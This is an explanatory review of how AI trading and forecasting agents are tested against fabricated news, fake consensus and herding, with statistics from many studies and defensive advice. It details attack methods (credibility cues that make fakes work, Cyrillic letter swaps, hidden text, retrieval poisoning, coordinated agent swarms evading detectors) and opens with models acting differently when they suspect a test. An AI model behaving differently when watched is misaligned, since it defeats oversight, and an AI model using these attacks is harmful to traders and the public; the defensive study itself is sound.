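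A newer model seems to need less of a hint that it is being tested before it changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. When one added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for the related Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

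These experiments are about cheating and caution, and belief in false news may work differently. A model that guesses the purpose of a test may be more sceptical than it would be in use, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the rate can also be too high.

One precaution is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, partly so that models have less reason to suspect a test. The owner of a trading agent can similarly replay a recorded day, with its actual headlines, prices and account balance, and insert one fake headline. The owner can also measure how much knowing about the test changes the model's behavior by running the same cases again with a sentence saying that the test checks whether the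 model believes false news. If attacks then succeed far less often, the model can resist better than it normally does, and any test whose purpose it might have guessed deserves less trust.

### False alarms

So far the tests have measured only how often an attack works. An agent that ignored all news would score perfectly on them but be useless for trading on news. Tests of a defence therefore also need to measure its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly blocks or discounts.

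A rate that sounds low can still bury the true alarms in false ones. Suppose that one item in 200 is fake, and that a filter catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine items. Out of 10,000 items, 50 are fake and the filter catches 45. The other 9,950 are genuine and it flags about 498 of them. Of 543 alarms, 45 are right, or about 8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of items that are fake, $c$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

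$$\frac{c\,p}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. The filter does much better where fakes are common: on a forum where one post in ten is fake, two thirds of its alarms would be right, so the owner may want to use it there but not on his main news feed. Accuracy is a poor measure of the filter's usefulness, because the filter classifies 95% of the 10,000 items correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% correctly.

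False alarms also add up across the items an agent reads for one decision. If an agent reads 40 genuine items before each trade and the filter flags each with a 5% chance, independently of the others, then 87% of trades go ahead with at least one genuine item missing. Often the missing item won't matter. Wang and Saxena therefore count false positives by run instead of by item, as the share of attack-free runs in which the defence interferes. Either count is reasonable, but flagging 5% of genuine items is very different from interfering in 5% of attack-free runs.

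The average false-positive rate can hide which genuine items the filter flags. Suppose 400 of the 9,950 genuine items are breaking news, and the filter flags all of them plus 98 routine items. Its false-positive rate is still 5%, but the agent never receives the news it is meant to trade on. This could easily happen because real breaking news normally has the same named sources and urgent wording that make fakes convincing. Testers should measure false positives separately on genuine items that resemble the fakes.

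### Comparing defences on a curve

Many filters give each item a trust score and block those below a threshold. Raising the threshold stops more fakes but also blocks more genuine news, so whoever chooses it can make either the attack success rate or the false-positive rate look good. Wang and Saxena recommend plotting the two rates against each other across all thresholds and comparing defences at the same false-positive rate.

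Here are two invented filters in front of an agent that fakes would otherwise deceive 62% of the time:

| False-positive rate | Attack success with filter A | Attack success with filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 5% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 15% | 4% |

A is twice as good as B for an agent that depends on fast news and can lose only 1% of it. B suits an agent that makes a few slow decisions a month and can miss a fifth of what it reads. If their makers advertised only attack success rates, 18% for A and 4% for B, B would seem the obvious choice for both agents. It also helps to plot the line for a filter that discards items at random. Randomly discarding 30% of all news would cut attack success from 62% to about 43%, so a filter whose curve lies near that line is not detecting anything.

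Some defences have no threshold to adjust, so they give a single pair of attack success and false positive rates. Wang and Saxena's best result comes from a pipeline in which three analyst agents report to an aggregator before a trader acts. They put its attack success rate at 9.5%, with roughly no false positives. The evidence on false positives is thin, because they tested the pipeline on eight stocks and it traded only one of them without an attack, so there was hardly any genuine trading for it to block.

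## Testing a trading agent with fabricated news

The 62% success rate quoted earlier comes from a benchmark that Wang and Saxena ran on their GPT-4o-mini trading agent and published in October 2026. They wrote 25 short fake news items, five for each of five techniques, and tested each item ten times on each of 15 US stocks, for a total of 3,750 runs.

| Technique | What the agent reads | Decisions changed |
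|---|---|---|
| False claim | One concrete piece of breaking news | 79.1% |
| Made-up indicators | A panel of technical readings | 64.8% |
| Fake consensus | Several supposed sources that agree | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few one-sided facts to decide on | 52.5% |
| Sentiment | A vague statement that opinion has turned | 50.7% |

They also ran 3,000 tests with injected instructions, some of which claimed authority over the agent or told it to drop its trading rules. These changed 14% of decisions, and the most successful kind changed only 23%. The gap between fabricated news and injected instructions is a little smaller than these figures suggest, because a quarter of the instructions tried to make the agent misuse tools, which it doesn't have. Without them, the overall figure rises to 16%. Nobody had tuned the instructions to this agent, so a determined attacker might do better. Still,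 a good score on a prompt-injection benchmark is weak evidence that an agent can handle false news.

Nearly all the successful attacks (95%) switched the action itself, for example from hold to sell. The rest changed only the number of shares.

### What the agent was about to do

The stock mattered more than the technique. False information changed 34% of decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon. Much of that difference seems to come from what the agent would have done without it. False information changed an average of 68% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent was going to hold and 48% on the five it was going to buy.

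Made-up indicators show the largest difference, succeeding 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold and 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena attribute the 12% figure to the genuine indicators in the prompt, which already justified buying. The fake indicators pointed to a rising price, so a simpler explanation is that an agent already about to buy would not change its decision even if it believed them. False claims worked in both situations, changing 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision.

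Each stock had only one undisturbed decision on the test date, so this comparison is between different companies. The five that the agent was going to buy may differ from the other ten in other ways, such as their industry or how much GPT-4o-mini's training data covered them. Testing the same stock on many dates could separate these effects.

The owner's settings also affected how often attacks succeeded. In a smaller test on five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the prompt told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% of the time when it told the agent to trade conservatively. With the conservative prompt, every attack failed on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but attacks still succeeded 70% of the time on the two it was about to buy.

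### Which events are easiest to fake

A second set of 22 fakes imitated particular events, with three runs per stock. Wang and Saxena sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of event | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% |
| Governance, insider dealing and short-sellers' reports | 64% |
| Corporate actions, such as takeovers | 58% |
| Market structure, such as unusual options trading | 54% |
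| The wider economy | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% |
| General mood about the stock | 26% |

The kind of event only roughly predicts how often a fabricated story changes trading decisions. Among stories about regulation and law, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while news of an investigation by the US securities regulator changed 29%.

Fake good news generally changed the agent's decisions more often than fake bad news. Reports of earnings above expectations changed 71% of decisions, while reports of earnings below them changed 22%. A rumour of a friendly takeover changed 78%, and news of a blocked merger changed 40%. The agent usually owned none of the stock, so good news could lead it to buy, while bad news often left it doing nothing, as it had already planned. Someone who tested this agent only with scandals would underestimate how easily it can be led to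 buy.

When fake news changed the agent's decision, the change was usually in the intended direction. Of 543 successful attacks in this set, 474 produced exactly the intended action, and in another 60, false bad news led the agent to cancel a planned purchase. Only vague stories about market mood moved the agent in the wrong direction about as often as the right one.

The agent did resist news about the wrong company. When Wang and Saxena gave it fabricated news about one company while it was deciding on another, only 7% of its decisions changed. Most of the changed decisions were about Nvidia, where news about another technology company could plausibly matter.

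### Wording and sources

Wang and Saxena reworded five fake reports, changing one feature at a time, to find out why some false claims, such as the chief executive's arrest, worked on every stock. Removing the named authority behind the arrest report cut its success from 100% to 0%, and so did removing the words that made it sound urgent. Phrases that marked a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. The length of a report made little difference.

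They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and not to the claim, which stayed the same. The evidence is thin, because they tried each fake on only one stock, with five runs per version. Whether the claim stayed the same is also debatable. An arrest by federal investigators is more specific than an arrest, and a sensible human trader might react to the first but wait for more information on the second.

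*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI forecasters, seems to contradict this result. Lu and Zhang planted articles in an archive of 17.4 million news stories, then asked forecasting systems to search it and give probabilities for 500 questions about real events. One planted article moved 56% of the forecasts it opposed across the 50% line, and five moved 69% to 73%. Five balanced articles on the same topic moved roughly a quarter, so not all of the effect came from the false content. When Lu and Zhang labelled the same planted articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the archive's most common outlets, the average shift was 21 percentage points for each label.

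Wang and Saxena think trading agents weigh attribution and forecasters ignore it, but the two experiments changed different things. One removed an authority from the text of the story, while the other changed the name of the publisher above it, and a model could easily respond to the first change and overlook the second. Lu and Zhang also used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model might pay more attention to the publisher. An owner who wants the agent to prefer certain outlets should enforce that in software before the model reads anything. The software also has to verify that each article came from the outlet it names. A filter that accepted only common publishers stopped articles from unknown sites but let the same articles through under a false publisher name.

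### Other news on the same day

Wang and Saxena tested whether genuine headlines would weaken the effect of a fake one. On three stocks, they mixed a single fake with 12, 60, 120 and then 240 other headlines, and the attack succeeded in every run.

However, the added headlines were general market commentary, repeated from a pool of twelve, with none about the company. The test therefore shows that a specific claim stands out from irrelevant text, but not what happens when a news agency contradicts that claim by reporting that the chief executive is at his desk. Wang and Saxena list this as future work.

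The nearest evidence comes from *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), which studied how fabricated articles affect models' stock forecasts. With one fabricated article, the forecast went in the attacker's direction 86% of the time. Adding a second that argued the opposite reduced this to 44%. But the share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% with no fabricated articles to 31% with both, so the conflict didn't make the models more cautious. They mentioned it in 83% of their written explanations but still made a definite forecast. If trading agents behave the same way, a denial might stop an attacker from choosing the direction of a trade without stopping the trade. An owner can test this by replaying a day with the fabricated article and a realistic denial from the company, then comparing the agent's order with the one it places without them.

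### What a stronger model can check

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their most successful fakes on five stocks, with three runs each, to test whether stronger models would resist them. The fakes still carried the label marking them as adversarial, which may have helped the stronger models.

| Model | False claim | Sentiment | Made-up indicators | Fake consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
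| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o's results suggest that a better model is good at noticing contradictions. Suppose the market data in the prompt lists a stock's relative strength index (a measure of recent price momentum from 0 to 100) as 61, but a fake panel shows 18. A model that compares the two can tell that one is wrong, and 61 fits the other prices in the prompt.

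Nothing in the prompt contradicts the arrest report, since yesterday's prices and trading volume would be the same whether or not the arrest happened. However well a model reasons, it would need an outside source to check the report, such as a second outlet with its own reporters or a statement from the company.

GPT-5 only partly fits this account. It fell for made-up indicators more often than GPT-4o, although that result comes from one fake and five stocks. It also never acted on the arrest report for the two stocks where it had no position. It had no better way to check the arrest than GPT-4o, so it presumably declined to trade on something it couldn't confirm. On the three stocks where it was already betting on a rise, the same report changed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs. Its average across all five fakes was 45%, close to GPT-4o's 44%.

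### Newer models

In tests published in November 2026, Zhang and Stadie used more recent models, though none of the strongest available by the end of that year. They asked each model to forecast stock returns from five news passages, then replaced one passage with a fabricated article. The article reported an invented event but gave no price or prediction, so the model had to infer whether the event would raise or lower returns. They counted how often forecasts that had contradicted the article's implied direction changed to match it.

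| Model | Opposing forecasts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% |

Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, since asking again without the article reversed 17% of forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also ran a control that Wang and Saxena lacked, putting a genuine recent article in the same place as the fake. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions, while the fabricated one changed 64%. Most of the effect therefore came from the false content rather than from adding a new article.

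The tests measured forecasts rather than trades, and an agent might forecast a fall without selling. The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of questions from a public forecasting benchmark, a fake news item reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty. Even so, there is no sign in the results that newer models have solved the problem.

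Zhang and Stadie then asked four of the models directly whether each passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine passages. If one item in 200 were fake, as in the earlier filter example, only about 1% of the flagged passages would be fake. Real and fabricated events are equally unfamiliar to a model if they date from after its training ended.

The models could still pick out the fabricated passage 94% of the time when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five was fabricated. But in ordinary forecasts from a single search, 95% of the explanations gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened.

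When every flagged passage was removed before the forecast, reversals fell from 74% to 23%, about the same level as with no fake news. This also removed 47% of genuine fresh articles.

### Whether the agent finds the fake

Wang and Saxena always put the fake in the agent's prompt. An agent that searches for its own news may never come across it. If $r$ is the chance that it retrieves the fake, $s$ the chance that its decision changes when it does, and $n$ the chance that its decision changes anyway, the overall rate is

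$$r s + (1 - r)\,n$$

In Zhang and Stadie's tests, a system that searched once by both keywords and meaning retrieved the fake in 15% of runs. It reversed 76% of opposing forecasts when it retrieved the fake and 20% when it didn't. The overall reversal rate works out to 28%, but only 8 percentage points of that come from the attack. Four other single-search methods retrieved the fake in 2% to 4% of runs.

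Forecasting systems that search more widely are much more likely to find evidence an attacker has planted. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions and let them search an archive containing one fake. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts. At least one agent or run found the fake 88% of the time in the AIA Forecaster and 90% of the time in the Grok system, compared with 17% for a single search on the same questions.

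In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But its forecast replaced the agents' average only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so its doubts almost never affected the final forecast. A tester who reads only an agent's reasoning could mistake such doubts for resistance.

One defence is to limit how many searches can return the same fake article. Zhang and Stadie split the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each and took the median. A single article could then affect only one of the eight forecasts, and reversals fell to 15%. Four differently written versions of the same story brought the rate back up to 38%, because they landed in several parts. The method also requires control of the archive, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have.

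### Small changes to genuine news

An attacker can also alter a true story. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) made changes that a person reading the page would not notice. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the trading system failed to connect the headline with the stock. In the other, they hid extra words in the page's code that made good news seem bad.

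Rizvani and colleagues attacked a more traditional system that combined a numerical price forecast with a language model's rating of each headline. It traded ten large US stocks over 14 months, starting with $1 million. In each simulation, the attacker altered the headlines about one stock on one day, and they repeated this for every combination of stock and day that had news. With FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, the system earned 19.2% without an attack. The letter swaps reduced this return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words reduced it by 3.2.

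One day's headlines can have this large an effect because a changed trade alters the cash available for every later trade. For the same reason, the results of individual attacks vary widely. The worst attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, while another accidentally raised it by 4.6.

Newer models were not always harder to fool. After the letter swaps, OpenAI's o3 still matched 88% of headlines to the right company, but the later GPT-5 matched only 50%, and FinBERT matched 1%. These attacks have a simple partial remedy because the text the model receives differs from the text a person sees. A small program that changed the Cyrillic letters back defeated that attack every time, although an attacker could use other characters. No such program can repair a false claim written in ordinary letters. Anyone can post a false claim, whereas these attacks require someone to write the headline or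 tamper with it before it reaches the system.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) slightly changed the meaning of news stories, for example by altering a figure or giving a different cause for a price movement. Its program used the agent's reactions to favour the kinds of change that had worked before. Over 60 days of Bitcoin data from spring 2023, it changed the agent's decision on 16 days (26.67%), compared with 13 days without that feedback. The program also added biases such as overconfidence to the agent's own instructions, which an outsider normally couldn't do. Without those biases, it changed the decision on 14 days.

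This is well below Wang and Saxena's 62%, even though 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false. Learning from the agent may still help an attacker, because the two studies used different agents and assets, and a slightly altered story gives an agent less reason to trade than an invented arrest. When Zhang and Stadie tested that last difference directly, a genuine article with one altered fact reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for a wholly invented one, but the altered article got past their filter 65% of the time. Wang and Saxena never revised their fakes, so someone who could watch their agent and rewrite failed attempts would probably do better than 62%.

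Liu and colleagues also gave their agent a summary of recent price history to compare with the news. The attack then succeeded on 11 of 60 days instead of 16. The comparison is sensible because a story about a collapse in demand should match the price movement, but a difference of five days could easily be chance.

### What happens to the money

Wang and Saxena ran their agent through two months of past prices for six stocks to see what repeated attacks would do to an account. The agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each piece of false good news led it to commit $16,000 to $17,000 of the $20,000 in the direction the attacker chose.

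The accounts nevertheless ended with $1,309 more on average than they would have had without the attack. Most of that came from the account trading the chipmaker Micron, which gained $4,904. The other five gained an average of $590, though the Apple account lost $698. The accounts also became riskier, as their largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average. False bad news cost $309 on average, mainly by keeping the agent out of stocks that rose. A single fake news item made little difference in either direction.

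Wang and Saxena estimate very roughly that an attacker could make $10 by trading ahead of one such agent, so the attack is hardly worth the trouble unless many agents read the same post.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer loss in a simulation of one month's trading in about 100 US stocks, starting with $5,000. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when fake news replaced it. It made about $317 less with fake news than with genuine news. An agent that followed fixed steps earned 5.8% with fake news, and its largest fall from a peak was only 1%. It kept an average of 27% of its money invested and never put more than 19% into one stock, while the other agent at one point had 77% in one. The fixed-step agent may have believed the fake news just as readily but risked less money on it. The simulation covered only one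 month and left out trading fees, so it can't show how large such losses usually are.

Average results can hide the damage done by fake news. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, forecasts got the price direction right 48% of the time without fake news and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the fake news pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The attacker was guessing and was right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out. Testers should therefore report results separately for days when the price moved as the fake news suggested and days when it didn't.

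## Testing the response to fake consensus

Wang and Saxena tested fake consensus with a single message that cited several supposed sources. A real promoter could post from fifty accounts, and an agent reading them would have to decide how much weight to give their agreement. The agent shouldn't simply ignore other people's opinions, because they often contain information. If three analysts each judge a share correctly two times in three and work independently, the majority is right 74% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 67% of the time, the same as the third analyst alone.

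### How a cascade starts

Agents can copy each other even if each one reasons well. Suppose a token is equally likely to be good or bad, and agents decide one at a time whether to buy it. Each agent's research is right two times in three. Each agent can see whether earlier agents bought, but not what their research found.

The first agent's research is favourable, so it buys. Anyone who sees the purchase can infer odds of 2 to 1 that the token is good. If the second agent's research is also favourable, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and that agent buys too. If its research is unfavourable, the two results cancel out. Assume that it then follows its own research and doesn't buy.

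The third agent, arriving after two purchases, can infer two favourable results, which make the odds 4 to 1. If its own research is unfavourable, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so it buys whatever its research finds. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third's purchase. It is in the same position and also buys, as does every agent after it.

Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in *A simple model of herd behavior* (1992), as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a paper on fads and fashions the same year. Every agent acts sensibly, yet the group uses only two agents' research. The two results are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however many agents join it. If 101 agents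 voted on their own research instead, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

A manipulator needs to make only the first two purchases to start a cascade. The later ones come from honest agents and make the token look far better supported than it is. After a hundred purchases, the evidence still justifies odds of only 4 to 1, but an agent that counted each purchase as separate research would be practically certain.

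In this example the price never changes. In a real market each purchase raises the price, so a late buyer pays more for the same evidence, and unfavourable research may be enough to stop it from buying. Ratings, follower counts and lists of trending shares have no similar mechanism to discourage latecomers.

### Counting sources

Posts need the same care as purchases. Suppose an agent puts the odds at 1 to 100 that a larger rival is about to buy a small drug company, and that each independent report of a takeover doubles those odds. After $k$ independent reports,

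$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times 2^k$$

Ten independent reports raise the odds to 1,024 to 100, a probability of about 91%. If one author wrote all ten, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 100, or about 2%. They should not rise at all if that author is a promoter who would have posted the rumour whether or not it was true.

Most real cases fall between these two. Ten journalists may have made their own calls but all spoken to the same banker. The effective number of sources expresses how many fully independent reports their $n$ reports are worth:

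$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the reports' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Fifty posts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 50/45.1, or about 1.1 independent posts. Adding more accounts barely raises this total, which can never exceed $1/r$, or 1.11 in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, the same fifty posts would be worth 8.5.

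Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors of equal size. For yes-or-no reports, it slightly overstates how many independent reports the evidence is worth. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.88 independent reports by the formula, but 1.70 by Shao and colleagues' exact calculation.

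It is hard to know $r$. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks, and a third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different arguments, but all started from the same credit-rating report. Bara proves that, in general, no method that uses only the analysts' reports can distinguish these cases. Wording is an unreliable sign of independence because independent observers may write nearly identical sentences and one source can produce ten posts that look nothing alike.

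Bara also made more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that extracted findings from invented documents. Combining the agent's reports as if they were independent gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because each extra report narrowed the range without adding much evidence. Drawing the reports from 16 separate documents fixed the problem. Filtering out near-duplicates did not, because the filter responded to wording. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups the filter found by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of true sources changed it by 0.04.

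Strong models weigh overlapping reports well when told how much they overlap. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 puzzles, each with two sources that made three yes-or-no reports. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from one source were correlated. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted. When the three reports were certain to agree, and so were worth only one report, it gave them the weight of 2.9.

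An owner might instruct the agent to count each source once. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this instruction helped Haiku when the extra reports added no new evidence. But when the reports were independent despite sharing a source label, it made both stronger models less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence.

### Forty-eight songs

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford reported an experiment in which cascades could develop among language models, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose songs to download. They used 48 newly generated songs, given as titles and lyrics, so that no model could already know them. Each agent received a short profile with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and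 decided which of the four to recommend.

For each of 13 models, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds". In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations, to measure the model's independent taste. In the other 16, 720 agents took turns, and each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. The experiment used 168,480 agents in all.

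To measure how far visible counts pulled a population from its independent taste, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is a song's share of recommendations in the independent world and $p_i$ its share when agents could see the counts. If two songs would split recommendations evenly but the counts push the split to 90–10, $D$ is about 0.37. If the counts change nothing, it is 0.

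Every model moved away from its independent taste. The average divergence was about nine times that of people in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and four times when it was ranked by popularity. With a ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far. Parallel worlds with the same model and the same songs also produced different hits.

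The results depended a lot on which agents chose first. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among the other 690, and its overall share with its share in the independent world. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of shares match perfectly.

| Population | Order of songs | Match with independent taste | Match between first 30 and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
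| People | Random | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | By popularity | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Random | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | By popularity | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Random | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | By popularity | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Early and late agents would agree somewhat anyway, because they run on the same model and share its taste. But with a ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent taste did for all 13 models. For Gemma 3 4B, the correlation with later popularity was 0.998 for the early choices and 0.118 for independent taste. The early agents were ordinary participants, so the experiment didn't test planted recommendations. However, they made up only 4% of each population, and a promoter could easily supply that many accounts.

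Among models, bad starts tended to last. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half matched independent taste better. Among people, the later half matched better in 15 of 16 worlds, so good songs were recovering from poor starts. Among models there was no consistent change, and with a ranked list the average change was close to zero. A longer run might have shown some recovery.

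The comparison with people is rough. People heard the music and downloaded songs, whereas agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, and the unranked human version used a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. People also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, while most models showed little such preference. Some of the apparent human herding with a ranked list may therefore have been reluctance to scroll.

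Reasoning models herded less, and so did models with higher general capability. With a ranked list, the non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85 with a ranked list and −0.55 with a random one. The reasoning models were also more capable on average, so these results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, was the exception and herded more than some non-reasoning models. Stronger models released since may do better, but in this experiment the models that herded less did not reliably correct a bad start.

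Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four helped every model, and average divergence with a ranked list fell from 1.19 to 0.75. A trading agent that looks only at the four most-discussed shares has a similar limit, because it never examines a share that nobody mentions. Its owner could have it pick some candidates without seeing how popular they are.

Which song to recommend has no correct answer, so an agent that recommends a popular one hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Hashemi and colleagues also didn't reward the agents for being right. Experiments with factual questions show more clearly when agreement leads a model into error.

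### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw replies from six simulated peers and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one 15.6% of the time. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the rate rose to 62.9%.

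Correct peers helped less. Models that started out wrong corrected themselves 32.7% of the time in the baseline and 51.5% when all six peers were right. Qu and colleagues note that this comparison is slightly uneven, because the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. The peers also gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not to help it solve a difficult problem.

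The average combines two different kinds of failure. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 96% of its correct answers when its peers unanimously disagreed, while Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18%. But Gemma also fixed just 5% of its mistakes when its peers were correct. A test that included only misleading peers would have made Gemma look like the better judge.

Some answers change just because the model answers a second time. When all six peers said they were unsure, the models still changed 25% of their answers.

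Who the peers claim to be also matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, varying only the labels on seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer.

| Label on the seven peers | Models adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% |
| Different group | 7.6% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

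Group labels affected the model's answers even when the labels were meaningless. When the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" without explanation, the model adopted its peers' wrong answer 16.4% of the time if they were also Blue and 4.2% if they were Green. These rates are much lower than those Qu and colleagues reported, but the models, questions and prompts were different.

In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a lone dissenter did not reduce the model's conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct peer from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct peer from the model's own group made almost no difference. In Solomon Asch's experiments with human participants in the 1950s, by contrast, one person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An owner who plans to protect an agent by adding one honest peer should therefore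 test whether that peer reduces the agent's conformity.

Asking the models to reason step by step halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. In Qu and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful answer changes when every peer was wrong but didn't reliably preserve helpful ones. Asking models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less willing to change it at all.

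An attacker's accounts can falsely claim to be trading agents built on the same model as the target, or to have passed a safety review. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed source of evidence changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing authenticates the claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models accepted a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an outside authority, such as an expert or several independent sources in agreement, than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief.

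### Producing the voices

Agents can now create the appearance of agreement with little supervision. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, with 10 running a campaign and 40 acting as ordinary users. The campaigners had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, without instructions on how to coordinate. In one version they knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held a strategy session every five rounds.

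Knowing their teammates helped the campaigners almost as much as holding meetings. Campaigners who knew only their shared goal gave 82% of their reposts to each other's posts, compared with 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they also held meetings. One campaigner said it was sharing a post because several teammates already had, so the campaigners were herding too. Reposts by ordinary users rose from 0.75 per campaign post with only a shared goal to 1.02 with known teammates and 1.19 with meetings, but comments stayed at about 0.33.

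This was a small simulation of politics, and an ordinary user who adopted the hashtag didn't necessarily support the campaign. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents. A token promoter could use the same set-up by giving ten agents a token to praise and a list of each other's accounts. Getting the accounts wouldn't be hard on a site like Moltbook, where owners had registered an average of 88 agents each.

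In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect such campaigns to become larger and harder to spot. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. Older detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike, so a swarm that varies its slang and posting times could evade them.

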